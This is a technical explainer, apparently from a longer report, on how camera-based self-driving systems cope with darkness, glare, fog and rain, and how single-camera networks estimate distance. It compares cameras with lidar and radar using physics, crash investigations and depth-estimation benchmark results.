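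On an unlit road the car depends on its headlights, whose light weakens with the square of the distance. The area of a pedestrian's image also shrinks with the square of the distance, so the total light the camera receives from the pedestrian falls with the fourth power. The camera receives a sixteenth as much light from a pedestrian at 60 metres as from the same pedestrian at 30. Miller notes that headlights work best on reflective things such as road signs and lane lines, and much less well on debris or people in dark clothes. A lidar's echo weakens only with the square of the distance, because its beam stays narrower than a person at these distances.

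Miller also judges that cameras still cannot match the eye in low light, but the gap is probably smaller than that suggests. A pupil can open to about 7 millimetres in the dark, compared with perhaps 4 for a car camera's lens opening, so the eye takes in three times as much light. But a good sensor registers a much larger share of the photons that reach it than the retina does.

A camera can also collect more light with a longer exposure, but this increases motion blur. At 36 frames a second, an exposure can last at most 28 milliseconds. In that time, a pedestrian crossing 20 metres ahead at walking pace moves about 7 pixels in the picture from the 50-degree lens. If the car is turning at 20 degrees a second, the whole scene smears by about 30 pixels. A 5-millisecond exposure cuts that smear to about 6 pixels but collects less than a fifth of the light. To improve low-light performance and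 reduce blur, Sony and Mobileye developed a mode for the new sensor that continuously captures two images with different exposures. Software can also align several short exposures and add them up, which recovers most of the light if the alignment is good.

### Glare and dynamic range

A pixel works like a bucket. Once it is full, further light changes nothing, and engineers call this saturation. Dynamic range is the ratio between the brightest and the darkest light that a sensor can record in one scene, and engineers express it in decibels:

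dynamic range = 20 log₁₀ (brightest/darkest)

Every 20 decibels of dynamic range multiplies the ratio between the brightest and darkest light a sensor can record by ten. Sony rates its sensor at up to 150 decibels, or about 30 million to one, but only 120 decibels, or a million to one, when the sensor guards against flicker. Many traffic lights and tail-lights use LEDs that pulse too fast for people to notice, and a very short exposure can fall between two pulses and record a red light as dark. To avoid this, the sensor keeps some exposures long, which reduces its range at the bright end.

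The eye has a much wider range if it has time to adapt, up to 14 powers of ten, or 280 decibels, but its range at any one moment is far narrower. Jiang and Fairchild (2021), in *Preliminary Result on the Direct Assessment of Perceptible Simultaneous Luminance Dynamic Range*, showed observers bright and dark areas together and found a maximum of about 3.3 powers of ten, or 66 decibels, because bright light scatters inside the eye and hides the dark areas. By this measure, a modern car sensor has a wider range than the driver's eye.

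However, the sensor's rating describes only the chip, which sits behind a lens and a windscreen that scatter light as the eye does. In most scenes, the camera can measure a brightness range of only three to four powers of ten, or 60 to 80 decibels. The sun always saturates the sensor. Sony's pixels fill at 47,000 candelas per square metre, and the sun is thousands of times brighter even a few degrees above the horizon. Its disc is only half a degree wide, about 30 pixels in the narrower view, so it hides little of the road. But sunlight that glances off a wet surface or scatters in a film of grease on the glass can blind the camera to a whole lane.

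Dirt on the glass blocks and scatters light. A speck of mud in front of the lens is too close to be in focus, so it slightly dims a broad patch of the picture instead of making a sharp black spot. A speck 1 millimetre wide in front of a 4-millimetre opening removes about 6 per cent of the light from that patch. A splash as wide as the opening blacks out the patch entirely. When the sun shines on the dirt, it also spreads stray light over the picture. Wipers clean the glass in front of Tesla's forward cameras, but the side and rear cameras have none.

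Strong light can also remove contrast without saturating any pixel. Miller describes two fatal crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas on Autopilot, an earlier driver-assistance system, drove into the sides of white lorry trailers crossing the road. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, found that the vision systems had failed to detect the trailers against a bright sky. Both cars also had forward radar, which did not prevent the crashes.

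### What "direct photon counting" can recover

In April 2025 a Wells Fargo analyst asked Elon Musk how Tesla would deal with sun glare, fog and dust, since glare blinds a camera. "Actually it does not blind the camera," Musk replied, according to Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call*. He said the usual processing washes out the image and Tesla had bypassed it with "direct photon counting". This, he said, let the car drive almost straight at the sun and see in what looks like complete darkness.

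The processing he meant happens in an image signal processor, a circuit that turns the sensor's readings into a picture for people. It removes noise, balances the colours, brightens the shadows and usually reduces the result to 8 bits, or 256 levels of brightness. Raw data can hold far more. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) uses 24-bit raw images from another Sony sensor, which allow about 17 million levels.

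The pixels in a car camera do not count photons. They accumulate electric charge roughly in proportion to the light, so "photon count" most likely means that Tesla feeds these raw values to the network instead of a finished picture. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD AI Demonstrates Superhuman Vision Through Blinding Sun Glare* (2026), an enthusiastic account, describes it this way. Basenor's *Tesla Photon Count Reconstruction, Explained in 5 Points*, on a vendor's blog, dates the first public version to January 2022, when one of Tesla's networks moved from 8-bit pictures to 10-bit raw values. The change reportedly brought modest but useful gains, raising recall, the share of real objects that the network finds, by 3.9 per cent and precision, the share of its detections that are real, by 1.7 per cent. Details remain scarce. In July 2025 Tesla asked the US regulator, NHTSA, to keep its presentation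 on the method confidential. A year later NHTSA, which is investigating Tesla crashes in poor visibility, requested a technical description in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

Raw sensor values can recover detail lost in processing, but not detail lost because a pixel was full. Suppose, as an invented example, that a pixel is full at 10,000 photons, and the processor turns everything above 4,000 white so that the rest of the picture looks natural. Under a low sun, a pixel on the lane collects 5,000 photons and a pixel on a pedestrian collects 4,500. Both are white in the finished picture, so the pedestrian is invisible. In the raw values they differ by 500, and the noise is only about 70, so a network can easily detect the pedestrian. In this case Musk is right, and the analyst is wrong that the camera is blinded.

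If the reflection were four times as strong, the lane would supply 20,000 photons and the pedestrian 18,000. Both pixels saturate at 10,000, so the raw values, like the picture, show no difference between them. Only a shorter exposure can separate them, which is why car sensors combine several exposures of different lengths.

Stray light is a harder case. Suppose the lane supplies 100 photons per pixel and the pedestrian 90, and a dirty windscreen adds 4,900 to both. The difference is still 10 photons, but the noise is about 70. Pooling 1,100 pixels would raise the difference to nearly five times the noise, which is enough to detect the pedestrian if the stray light is perfectly even. But a variation of just 1 per cent in the stray light across the picture is 49 photons, about five times the difference between the pedestrian and the lane.

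KOCPC reported that in May 2026 Musk posted an ordinary night image next to what he called a photon count reconstruction, in which houses, trees and vehicles were easy to make out. The comparison suggests that raw data hold detail the ordinary image loses. But a network can also fill gaps with guesses, so a clear reconstruction is weak proof of what the sensor recorded. A better test is whether using the raw data improves detection.

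*ILLRAW* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on 7,785 photographs from *Towards RAW Object Detection in Diverse Conditions* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024), taken indoors and outdoors in nine kinds of light and weather. The scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. The first two columns of scores come from the same standard detector, and the third from that detector with a new input stage that treats bright and dark regions differently.

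| Condition | Finished pictures | Raw values | Raw values, adapted detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal light | 21.0 | 20.6 | 26.7 |
| Low light | 16.1 | 16.7 | 20.9 |
| Rain | 15.7 | 17.3 | 23.3 |
| Fog | 14.4 | 14.6 | 18.4 |

Raw values alone made little difference, though with another detector they raised the overall score from 16.6 to 20.5. The adapted detector did better in every condition and closed much of the gap between rain and normal light, but it did not close the gap for fog. The fog score was 69 per cent of the normal-light score both with finished pictures and with the adapted detector, and the ratio for low light also barely changed. These ratios are only a rough guide, because the photographs are not driving footage and each condition has its own scenes. They are consistent with the physics, since skipping the processor recovers what it discarded, while fog removes contrast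 before the light reaches the sensor. Thirumalai of Waymo told Axios that "if you just can't see it, the AI can't do much", which is true of fog and full pixels but not of detail that only the processor discarded.

### Fog, for a camera and for a lidar

Fog droplets scatter light out of the line of sight and scatter daylight into it. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, use the standard model, Koschmieder's law, to add fog to simulated camera images. For an object at distance d,

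I = J e^(−βd) + A(1 − e^(−βd))

where J is the light the object would send in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog and β measures how thick the fog is. The first term fades with distance while the second grows until everything looks like A. The contrast between an object and its background therefore falls as

C = C₀ e^(−βd)

where C₀ is the contrast in clear air. By convention, visibility is the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast remains. Since the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3, that distance is about 3/β.

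A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, out and back, so the share of its energy that survives is e^(−2βd). With a visibility of 60 metres, β is 0.05 per metre:

| Distance to object | Contrast left for a camera | Lidar energy left |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 47% | 22% |
| 30 m | 22% | 5% |
| 60 m | 5% | 0.25% |
| 90 m | 1.1% | 0.01% |

The two columns measure different things. A camera adds up all the light that arrives during the exposure, so it has to detect a faint difference on top of the light scattered by the fog. A lidar records when the light arrives. Fog near the car returns an echo before the object does, so the lidar can detect the object from a very weak echo, as long as that echo is stronger than the noise in its detector. This may explain the lidar's success in Dolgov's dust storm. But when the fog's echo is stronger than the object's, the lidar reports a false point close to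 the car, an error that Panwar and colleagues build into their simulated lidar.

In daylight, a camera can also detect objects whose contrast is below 5 per cent. If an object's contrast is C and the camera collects N photons from it, the signal is CN and the noise is √N, so the signal-to-noise ratio is C√N. In this fog, contrast drops to 1 per cent at about 92 metres. To reach a ratio of 5 there, the camera needs 250,000 photons from a person, or about 250 per pixel, which daylight supplies easily. People can also detect contrasts below 5 per cent in good conditions. Even so, Musk's claim in the same call that Tesla's cars see in fog "probably slightly better than people" is plausible by day, though he gave no measurement. At 120 metres the contrast is only 0.25 per cent, and a camera would need 400 times as many photons as at 60 metres for the same ratio. Patches in the fog and small differences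 between pixels would swamp so faint a signal. At night, headlights also light up the fog directly in front of the car.

Lidar's performance in fog depends partly on its wavelength. *Polarisation multiplexing ring-cavity fibre laser for dual-comb generation* (2025) reviews evidence that lidar at 905 nanometres, a common wavelength in cars, can measure up to 60 per cent further in fog than lidar at 1,550 nanometres. Much longer wavelengths may do even better. *Metrology-grade mid-infrared spectroscopy for multi-dimensional perception* (2026) describes a fog-chamber test in which noise completely hid a steel target from a near-infrared lidar, while a mid-infrared lidar could still resolve its shape. The target was only 1.62 metres away, so the technique is not yet ready for cars.

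### Why radar gets through

Fog droplets are between about 1 and 40 thousandths of a millimetre wide, which is larger than the wavelength of visible light or of a car's lidar, so they scatter the light that hits them. A 77-gigahertz radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, at least a hundred times the width of the droplets. A wave that long moves the charges throughout a droplet back and forth together, and the droplet gives off only a weak wave of its own. The scattered power falls with the fourth power of the wavelength, so the radar wave loses little power in fog. The same applies to most airborne dust, and Waymo cites its radar as useful in both conditions.

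Rain weakens radar more than fog does because raindrops are often a millimetre or more across, close to the radar's wavelength. By the usual formula for radio links, a radar pulse in a downpour of 50 millimetres an hour loses somewhat more than half of its energy travelling to an object 100 metres away and back. This shortens the radar's range, but the radar still works. Snowflakes, which are larger than raindrops, hide parts of the scene from a camera and can each return a false echo to a lidar. Dry snow affects radar much less, but a thick layer of wet snow on the bumper in front of the radar can block it.

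### Slowing down, as people do

Defenders of cameras can reply that people drive in fog too, and they slow down. How slow a car must go follows from the stopping distance. If D is the distance the car can see, and t and a are again the delay and the deceleration, the highest safe speed is

v = a(√(t² + 2D/a) − t)

A car that sees 60 metres ahead, reacts after 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop within that distance from at most 24 metres per second, or 86 kilometres per hour. It covers 12 metres during the delay and 48 while braking. On a wet road, with half the braking, the limit falls to 63 kilometres per hour.

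| Distance the car can see | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 114 km/h | 83 km/h |
| 60 m | 86 km/h | 63 km/h |
| 30 m | 58 km/h | 43 km/h |
| 15 m | 39 km/h | 29 km/h |

With 60 metres of sight on a dry road, a human who takes 1.5 seconds to react could safely drive at only 69 kilometres per hour. A camera car that reacts faster can drive faster in the same fog and be just as safe. But its speed should depend on the distance at which its network detects obstacles reliably. If the network needs 22 per cent of the clear-air contrast instead of 5 per cent, that distance drops from 60 metres to 30, and the car's limit on a dry road becomes 58 kilometres per hour.

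The reply works well in a city. A taxi at 25 miles per hour (40 kilometres per hour) needs only 16 metres to stop on a dry road and 26 on a wet one, and visibility in steady fog or rain is rarely shorter than that. Cars with other sensors sometimes need to slow down too. Miller mentions a Waymo taxi that met dense fog in San Francisco, found a safe place to pull over and suspended the trip. He argues that a car without radar could not have proceeded in that fog, but the Waymo also stopped, so the case mostly shows that it could still pull over safely.

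Slowing down helps little when visibility drops faster than the car can brake. A car that comes over a crest into a low sun at 24 metres per second can rely on what it saw a moment earlier for fixed objects. But it takes 4.5 seconds to stop, and in that time a pedestrian can walk almost 7 metres, enough to get from the verge to the far side of the first lane. A dust cloud that hides a stationary car is worse, because the camera has no earlier view of what is inside. If visibility drops to 20 metres at the same speed, the moving car hits the stationary one at about 22 metres per second.

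Slowing down in fog on a motorway risks a collision with faster traffic behind, but keeping up speed is dangerous too. A car travelling at 30 metres per second with 60 metres of sight will hit a stopped car at 19 metres per second, or 68 kilometres per hour. Radar could detect the stopped car through the fog and let the Tesla brake earlier, though ordinary radars have difficulty with stationary objects.

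### Measured detection in fog and darkness

Panwar and colleagues tested cameras, lidar and radar in simulated fog. They recorded 666 scenes, each 20 seconds long and half of them at night, and produced four versions of each: clear air and visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. Only the fog differs between versions, so it accounts for any difference in detection. Adding radar to cameras and lidar improved detection at every fog density. That result deserves some caution because they did not simulate any effect of fog on radar, which they considered negligible. The physics supports that choice, but simulated radar also lacks many of the stray reflections that degrade real radar data. The scenes also include no annotated pedestrians, which are much weaker radar targets than cars.

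Two of their other findings favour Tesla's approach. Detectors trained directly on foggy images did better than detectors given images cleaned up by dehazing software. The usual scores for how closely a cleaned image matches the clear original were also poor predictors of detection performance. A picture that looks better to people is not necessarily a better input for a network, which is Musk's argument for skipping the image signal processor. Training on a mixture of fog densities also beat training on a single density, without extra data.

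*DepthVision* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2025) uses lidar to compensate for darkness. It turns lidar points into artificial camera-like images and blends these with the real ones, giving the artificial image more weight where the real one is dark. General-purpose AI models that answer questions about pictures did substantially better on night scenes with the blended images than with camera images alone. But the team did not retrain these models, which had learned mostly from ordinary pictures. A network trained on years of raw night-time video should gain less from the added lidar, though the experiment did not measure how much less.

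### The dummy in reflective strips

The IIHS tested night-time pedestrian braking on three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. It drove each at 25 miles per hour towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the car's path at a right angle. The researchers repeated the runs with no street lighting, with 10 lux and with the recommended 20 lux. They also varied the dummy's clothes. The outfits included an all-black one and a reflective jacket over black trousers (Carrier Management, 2025), as well as one with the reflective strips that road workers wear.

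Zino's *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems* reports that the Honda hit the dummy in 84 per cent of runs and the Mazda in 88 per cent, while the Subaru avoided it in every run but one. Reflective clothing, which should make a pedestrian easier to see, made things worse. According to Streetsblog USA's *Alarming report shows that two auto braking systems can't see people* (2025), the Honda and the Mazda hit the dummy with reflective strips every time, whatever the lighting, without slowing down at all. The Honda also hit the dummy in the reflective jacket every time. The Subaru's one failure came with the strips at 10 lux, and even then it slowed by more than 80 per cent.

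The Subaru's braking system uses two forward cameras, while the Honda's and the Mazda's combine a camera with a radar. The Subaru did far better in this test, and radar did not prevent the other two cars' failures. Three cars are far too few to rank the sensors, and driver-assistance systems are much simpler than the software in a driverless taxi. But a lack of light probably did not cause the failures, because reflective strips send more light back to the camera and the Subaru stopped for the same dummy under the same lighting. Most likely, the Honda's and Mazda's software had learned to recognise the shape of a person and failed to detect it in a few bright bands moving through the dark.

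## Judging distance with one camera

Even a sharp, well-exposed picture doesn't record how far away things are. Software that finds a pedestrian in it must also work out whether he is 30 metres away or 90. From a single picture, it can do so only by adding outside information, such as the camera's height above the road or the usual width of a car. Tesla's cars have more to work with, because they have eight cameras and record video. An estimate from one picture needs no other viewpoint and no movement, but it depends more than any other kind on outside information.

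### Why one picture has no scale

The standard model treats a camera as a box with a pinhole. Light from each point in the scene passes straight through the hole and lands on the sensor. Take a point X metres to the side of the camera's axis, Y metres below it and Z metres ahead. Similar triangles give its position in the picture, in pixels from the centre:

x = fX/Z and y = fY/Z

Here f is the focal length in pixels, which depends on the lens and the sensor. A camera that takes pictures 2,800 pixels wide through a lens covering 70 degrees has a focal length of about 2,000 pixels, and all the examples below use that figure. An object 1 metre wide and 100 metres away then appears 20 pixels wide.

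If X, Y and Z all double, the factor of two cancels and x and y stay the same. A real car 100 metres away and a perfect half-size model 50 metres away therefore look identical in a picture, and no software can distinguish them using the picture alone. People judge distances in a photograph of a street fairly well because they know how big cars, doors and other people are. Without such clues, distance is ambiguous. *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a blank wall, which may be 1 metre or 5 metres from the camera.

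The lens's focal length adds another ambiguity, since an object close to a camera with a short focal length can look like the same object further from a camera with a long one. A carmaker can measure the focal length in the factory, so this is mostly a problem for software that handles pictures from unknown cameras.

### Distance from the road surface

Most things that a car must not hit stand on the road, and the camera's height above the road is a known length. If the road is flat and the camera points level, the horizon runs through the centre of the picture, and an object on the road touches it y pixels lower. The road is H metres below the camera, so

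Z = fH/y

For a camera 1.4 metres above the road with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a car 100 metres away touches the road 28 pixels below the horizon. If the software places that point one pixel too high, it estimates 104 metres. A one-pixel error shifts the estimate by about Z²/(fH), where Z is the distance, f is the focal length in pixels and H is the camera's height, so the error grows with the square of the distance.

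Camera tilt causes a larger error. If the camera points 0.1 degrees higher or lower than the software assumes, the whole picture shifts by 3.5 pixels and the distance estimate changes by about 12 metres. A sharper camera doesn't help, because the error doesn't depend on focal length. For a tilt of θ radians, it is about θZ²/H, where Z is the distance and H is the camera's height above the road.

| True distance | Pixels below the horizon | Error from one pixel | Error from 0.1° of tilt | Error from a 10% wrong size |
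|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 112 | 0.2 m | 0.8 m | 2.5 m |
| 50 m | 56 | 0.9 m | 3 m | 5 m |
| 100 m | 28 | 3.6 m | 12 m | 10 m |
| 200 m | 14 | 14 m | 50 m | 20 m |

A braking car's nose can easily dip by one degree. That shifts the picture by 35 pixels, so the point where the car ahead meets the road rises above the horizon the software assumes, and the formula gives no distance. The software therefore has to find the horizon again in each picture. *Real time vehicle distance estimation using single view geometry* (Ali, 2020) does this from the lane boundaries, which are parallel on the road and converge in the picture, and also calculates the camera's height from the lane markings.

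Real roads are not flat either. If the road rises by 0.4 metres on the way to a car 100 metres ahead, the car touches the road 20 pixels below the horizon instead of 28, and the formula gives 140 metres. As *Integration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Full-Vehicle Level* explains, the method requires the target to stand on the same plane as the camera car, but lane markings can correct for slopes. A lane 3.6 metres wide is 72 pixels wide at 100 metres, whatever the road's height there.

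The method also fails for overhanging objects. The underside of a lorry trailer may be 1.1 metres above the road, only 0.3 metres below the camera. At 50 metres, its edge appears 12 pixels below the horizon. Software that mistook this edge for the point where the trailer meets the road would put the trailer 233 metres away.

### Distance from known size

If the software recognises an object and knows its usual width W, the width w in the picture gives the distance directly:

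Z = fW/w

Software can also estimate distance by comparing an object's size in the image with its assumed real size. For example, a car 1.8 metres wide is 36 pixels wide at 100 metres. The slope of the road and the tilt of the camera don't affect this method, but any error in the assumed size produces a proportional error in the distance, so assuming a width 10 per cent too large makes the distance 10 per cent too long. Car widths vary by about that much, and people's heights vary more. A child 1.1 metres tall and 20 metres away is 110 pixels tall, and software that mistook the child for an adult of 1.7 metres would estimate the distance at 31 metres.

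The table shows that road contact is the better clue nearby and size is better far away. Their errors have different causes, so software can combine the two clues to get a more accurate estimate. At 100 metres, if the errors are independent, combining an estimate with a 12-metre error from tilt and one with a 10-metre error from size would reduce the error to a little under 8 metres.

### The first single-camera cruise control

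Adaptive cruise control keeps a set gap to the car ahead. In 2003, when carmakers used radar or lidar for this, Stein, Mano and Shashua showed in *Vision-based ACC with a single camera* that one camera could do the job. They worked out how geometry limits the accuracy of distance and closing-speed estimates, and drove a test car with their system for thousands of miles on highways. Amnon Shashua was a co-founder of Mobileye.

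Their bound on distance error is derived from the point where a vehicle touches the road. *Monocular Vision Methods for Vehicle Distance Estimation* (Adrian, 2025), a summary on a circuit-board supplier's blog, puts the error for the camera they considered at about 10 per cent at 90 metres. The formula above gives the same result for a one-pixel error and a camera typical of the period, with a focal length of 740 pixels and a height of 1.2 metres. A current camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels would reduce the error from one pixel to about 4 per cent, but it would not reduce the error from tilt.

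A 10 per cent error in distance is acceptable when following another car. If the estimate is 90 metres, it hardly matters whether the true gap is 81 metres or 99, as long as the software detects early when the gap starts to shrink. A consistent error in distance causes the same percentage error in closing speed. If every distance estimate is 10 per cent too long, a closing speed of 5 metres per second comes out as 5.5, and a closing speed of zero still comes out as zero.

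### Braking without knowing the distance

As a car approaches an obstacle, the obstacle's image grows. Its width in pixels is w = fW/Z, and dividing this by the rate at which it grows gives

w/(dw/dt) = Z/v

where v is the closing speed. The result is the time to collision, the time left if the closing speed stays the same. Both the focal length and the object's real width have cancelled, so the method works just as well for a lorry, a child or something the software has never seen.

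Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is 100 metres away and the gap is closing at 20 metres per second. The car is 36.0 pixels wide in the image, and a tenth of a second later, at 98 metres, it is 36.7 pixels wide. It has grown by about 2 per cent, so 4.9 seconds are left before contact, which matches 98 metres divided by 20 metres per second.

The hard part is measuring a change of seven-tenths of a pixel. If the software gets the growth wrong by a tenth of a pixel, the answer moves to 4.3 or 5.7 seconds. Over half a second the image grows by 4 pixels, so the same error matters far less, but by then the gap has shrunk by 10 metres. Small objects are even harder to measure. A tyre 0.6 metres wide at the same distance spans 12 pixels and grows by a quarter of a pixel in a tenth of a second.

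People seem to brake in this way. In 1976 the psychologist D. N. Lee proposed that drivers watch how fast the time to collision itself is falling. If a car brakes with deceleration a, this rate is

aZ/v² − 1

To stop exactly at an obstacle, a driver closing at speed v from distance Z has to brake at v²/2Z. The time to collision then falls by half a second every second. If it falls faster, the driver has to brake harder. For example, a driver closing at 20 metres per second from 100 metres needs to brake at 2 metres per second squared. At only 1, the time to collision initially falls by 0.75 seconds every second, and the driver can detect the shortfall without knowing the distance, the speed or the size of the obstacle.

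*Visual Control of Braking* tested this by having people brake during a simulated approach to an object. The object either stood on a chequered ground, which gave clues to distance and speed, or had no background. The average rate was −0.51, and neither the ground nor the object's size made any overall difference. This supports Elluswamy's comparison with human drivers in one respect, because it means a driver can brake well without good distance estimates.

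Dagan, Mano and colleagues applied the idea to cars in *Forward collision warning with a single camera*. Their system computes the time to collision, and whether the two vehicles are on a collision course, directly from the size and position of the vehicle ahead in the picture.

Time to collision cannot always replace distance. If the car ahead drives at the same speed, its image does not grow, and the time to collision is infinite whether the gap is 50 metres or 5. The software needs at least a rough distance in metres to choose a safe gap or judge whether there is room to merge.

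### How networks learn distance

A depth network takes a picture and returns a distance for every pixel. It learns to do this from examples, without hand-written rules about road contact or known sizes. During training, the network estimates distances in many pictures where the true distances are known, usually from lidar, and adjusts its weights to reduce the error. A car without lidar may therefore still use a network trained on lidar measurements. Other networks learn from pairs of pictures taken side by side, without any measured distances. Researchers also train networks on large mixtures of datasets. To remove the ambiguity caused by different lenses, many networks either convert all pictures to one standard focal length or take the direction of each pixel's ray as an extra input.

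Researchers mostly report two scores. The relative error is the average over all pixels of

|p − g|/g

where p is the predicted distance and g the true one. The other score is the share of pixels whose prediction is within a factor of 1.25 of the truth. This is a lenient test, since for an object 100 metres away any answer between 80 and 125 metres passes. Many papers also report scores after multiplying each prediction by whatever factor best fits the true distances. Such scores show whether the network gets the shape of the scene right, but they hide errors of scale, which a car on the road has no lidar to correct.

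The best-known study of what such a network learns is *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (van Dijk and de Croon, 2019). They tested MonoDepth, a network trained on KITTI, a set of driving recordings from Karlsruhe. They cut cars out of KITTI pictures and pasted them into others as if they were up to three times further away. When the pasted car was both smaller and closer to the horizon, as it would be in reality, the network judged its distance well. When they moved the car towards the horizon without shrinking it, the network still did fairly well. But when they shrank the car and left its point of contact with the road in place, the estimate did not change, which showed that MonoDepth had learned to use road contact and ignore size.

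The network therefore had the weaknesses of the road-contact method. When van Dijk and de Croon cropped the pictures higher or lower to imitate a tilted camera, the horizon in the network's depth map moved by only 71 per cent of the true shift. At that rate, if the car's nose dipped by 1 degree, about 10 pixels of the shift would go uncorrected in the example camera, and the network would estimate the distance to a car 100 metres away as 156 metres.

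MonoDepth also needed a visible edge where an object met the road. When the researchers pasted a fridge and a dog into the road, the depth map showed flat road where they stood. Once the researchers painted a dark shadow beneath them, like the one under nearly every car in KITTI, the network detected the dog and the lower part of the fridge. It also detected a plain black triangle, and changing the triangle's colour made little difference.

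This was one network trained on one dataset, and the newest networks are different. Jiang and colleagues tested 11 models on pairs of pictures that a robot arm had taken of the same tables along the same path, once with objects on the tables and once without. The objects reduced the error of scale in 10 of the models, and the share of images with badly wrong distances fell from 49 to 30 per cent. Distances in the background also improved, so the objects helped the models judge the scale of the whole scene. Modern networks probably do use the sizes of familiar things, though the objects also added texture and shape to bare tables, which may explain some of the improvement.

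### How good the best networks are on the road

Jiang and colleagues ran 11 recent models on seven public datasets. Two of these, KITTI and DDAD, consist of driving scenes, and DDAD comes from several cameras around a car. The table gives the share of pixels whose estimated distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance, with and without the camera's focal length.

| Model | KITTI, focal length known | KITTI, unknown | DDAD, focal length known | DDAD, unknown |
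|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric3D-v2 | 98.0% | – | 93.8%* | – |
| UniK3D | 97.8% | 95.8% | 90.7% | 75.7% |
| UniDepthV2 | 97.7% | 95.4% | 89.5% | 77.7% |
| MetricAnything (point-map version) | 96.6% | 93.1% | 91.3%* | 90.0%* |
| FoundationGeo | 96.1% | 96.1% | 87.2% | 74.4% |
| MoGe-3 | 92.6% | 55.3% | 85.2% | 71.9% |
| Depth Pro | 88.8% | 38.3% | 41.1% | 35.1% |

\* The model's training data included DDAD.

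The best models have relative errors of 5 to 6 per cent on KITTI, and about 13 to 14 per cent on DDAD if they were not trained on it. Knowing the focal length helps most models, and some give usable estimates only with it. The focal length is known in a self-driving car, so the columns with a known focal length better indicate what a carmaker could achieve.

Developers' own results look somewhat better than those from the independent test. *MetricAnything* (2026) reported 97.7 per cent on KITTI without the focal length, where Jiang and colleagues measured 93.1. The test procedures differ, so both figures may be right. *FoundationGeo* (2026) reported the best average rank over seven datasets and noted that some rivals do well on one kind of scene and much worse on another. In the independent test it came third of the seven models that can work without a known focal length.

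Over all seven datasets, which are mostly indoor or close-range scenes, even the best model failed badly on 7.7 per cent of images, meaning fewer than half of the pixels passed the test. In 79 per cent of such failures across all models, the shape of the scene was right and only the scale was wrong. The models did better on driving scenes. There was no KITTI image on which most of them failed, and with the focal length known, the best ones got the overall scale of every KITTI image right to within a factor of 1.25. This is to be expected, because a road scene nearly always contains lane lines, cars and a flat surface at a fixed distance below the camera.

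The remaining error in driving scenes is mostly an error of shape. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), a survey, scores models after fitting their predictions to the true distances. Even after this fitting, FoundationGeo has a relative error of 4.9 per cent on KITTI and 9.4 per cent on DDAD, which a better estimate of scale cannot remove.

Allowing for a 10 per cent error in distance slows a car only slightly. By the stopping formula, a car with 100 metres of clear road can safely drive at 114 kilometres per hour on a dry surface. If its distance estimate could be 10 per cent too long, it has to assume 91 metres and drive at 109. The danger comes from rare large errors, such as the trailer that seems to be at 233 metres, and an average does not show these.

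### Error at highway distances

Scores on benchmarks such as KITTI come mostly from pixels that show things close to the car, because nearby road and buildings fill most of the picture and the lidar returns fewer points from far away. In *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving*, Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues (2026) recorded streets in three German cities with lidars that reach beyond 400 metres. They scored three leading networks separately at different distances, without retraining them.

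| Model | Relative error, 0–100 m | 100–200 m | Over 200 m | Pixels within a factor of 1.25, 0–100 m | 100–200 m | Over 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapAnything | 15% | 52% | 78% | 81% | 11% | 0% |
| Depth Anything 3 | 27% | 48% | 71% | 51% | 11% | 0.6% |
| UniDAC | 39% | 33% | 57% | 23% | 35% | 1.2% |

All three put distant things too close, starting somewhere between 75 and 125 metres. With its error of 52 per cent, MapAnything would typically place a car that is 150 metres away at about 70 metres. Such an error leads to needless braking rather than a crash, but a car cannot plan a lane change at speed if its network places everything beyond 100 metres within a narrow range of distances. MapAnything ranked first overall but worst beyond 200 metres, so an overall score is a poor guide to highway driving.

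Schwarzkopf and colleagues attribute the failure to training data that consist mainly of close-range lidar points. If so, the remedy is more suitable data, as Tesla would argue. In *TruckDrive*, Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues (2026) indicate how much such data helps. They trained networks on highway recordings made from a lorry, with lidar measurements out to several hundred metres. The best single-picture network at short and medium range, UniDepthV2, had an average error of 2.7 metres up to 50 metres away, 10.6 metres between 50 and 150, and 28 metres between 150 and 250. Beyond 250 metres, the average error was about 100 metres.

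These errors are still large, at roughly 10 per cent at 100 metres and 14 per cent at 200, but they are much smaller than those of the untrained networks in the German test. The two tests used different scenes, cameras and models, so training may not account for the whole improvement. Limited computing power causes part of the remaining error. Ghilotti and colleagues report that camera-based models had to shrink the eight-megapixel pictures threefold to fit the available computing budget, which discards most of the detail on distant objects.

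Some vehicles need to judge distance farther ahead than others. A fully loaded lorry travelling at 120 kilometres per hour takes more than 150 to 200 metres to stop, according to Ghilotti and colleagues, most of whom work for Torc Robotics, a developer of driverless lorries. The car in the earlier example needed 90 metres at 108 kilometres per hour. The single-picture errors hardly matter for a car in town but are a serious limitation for a lorry on the highway. Networks that compared images from two cameras did better at every distance in both tests.

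### Pictures of things that are not there

A network that has learned what roads and objects usually look like can misjudge distance when a flat surface carries a picture of them. Jiang and colleagues found a mild form of this in an older set of indoor recordings, in which a camera filmed boards with and without posters. Nobody had designed the posters to deceive a network, but all 11 models underestimated the distance to the boards that had them, typically by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. The models made no such consistent error when there were no posters. The boards were only a metre or two away, and the recordings differed in other ways besides the posters, so the result is weak evidence about billboards on a highway.

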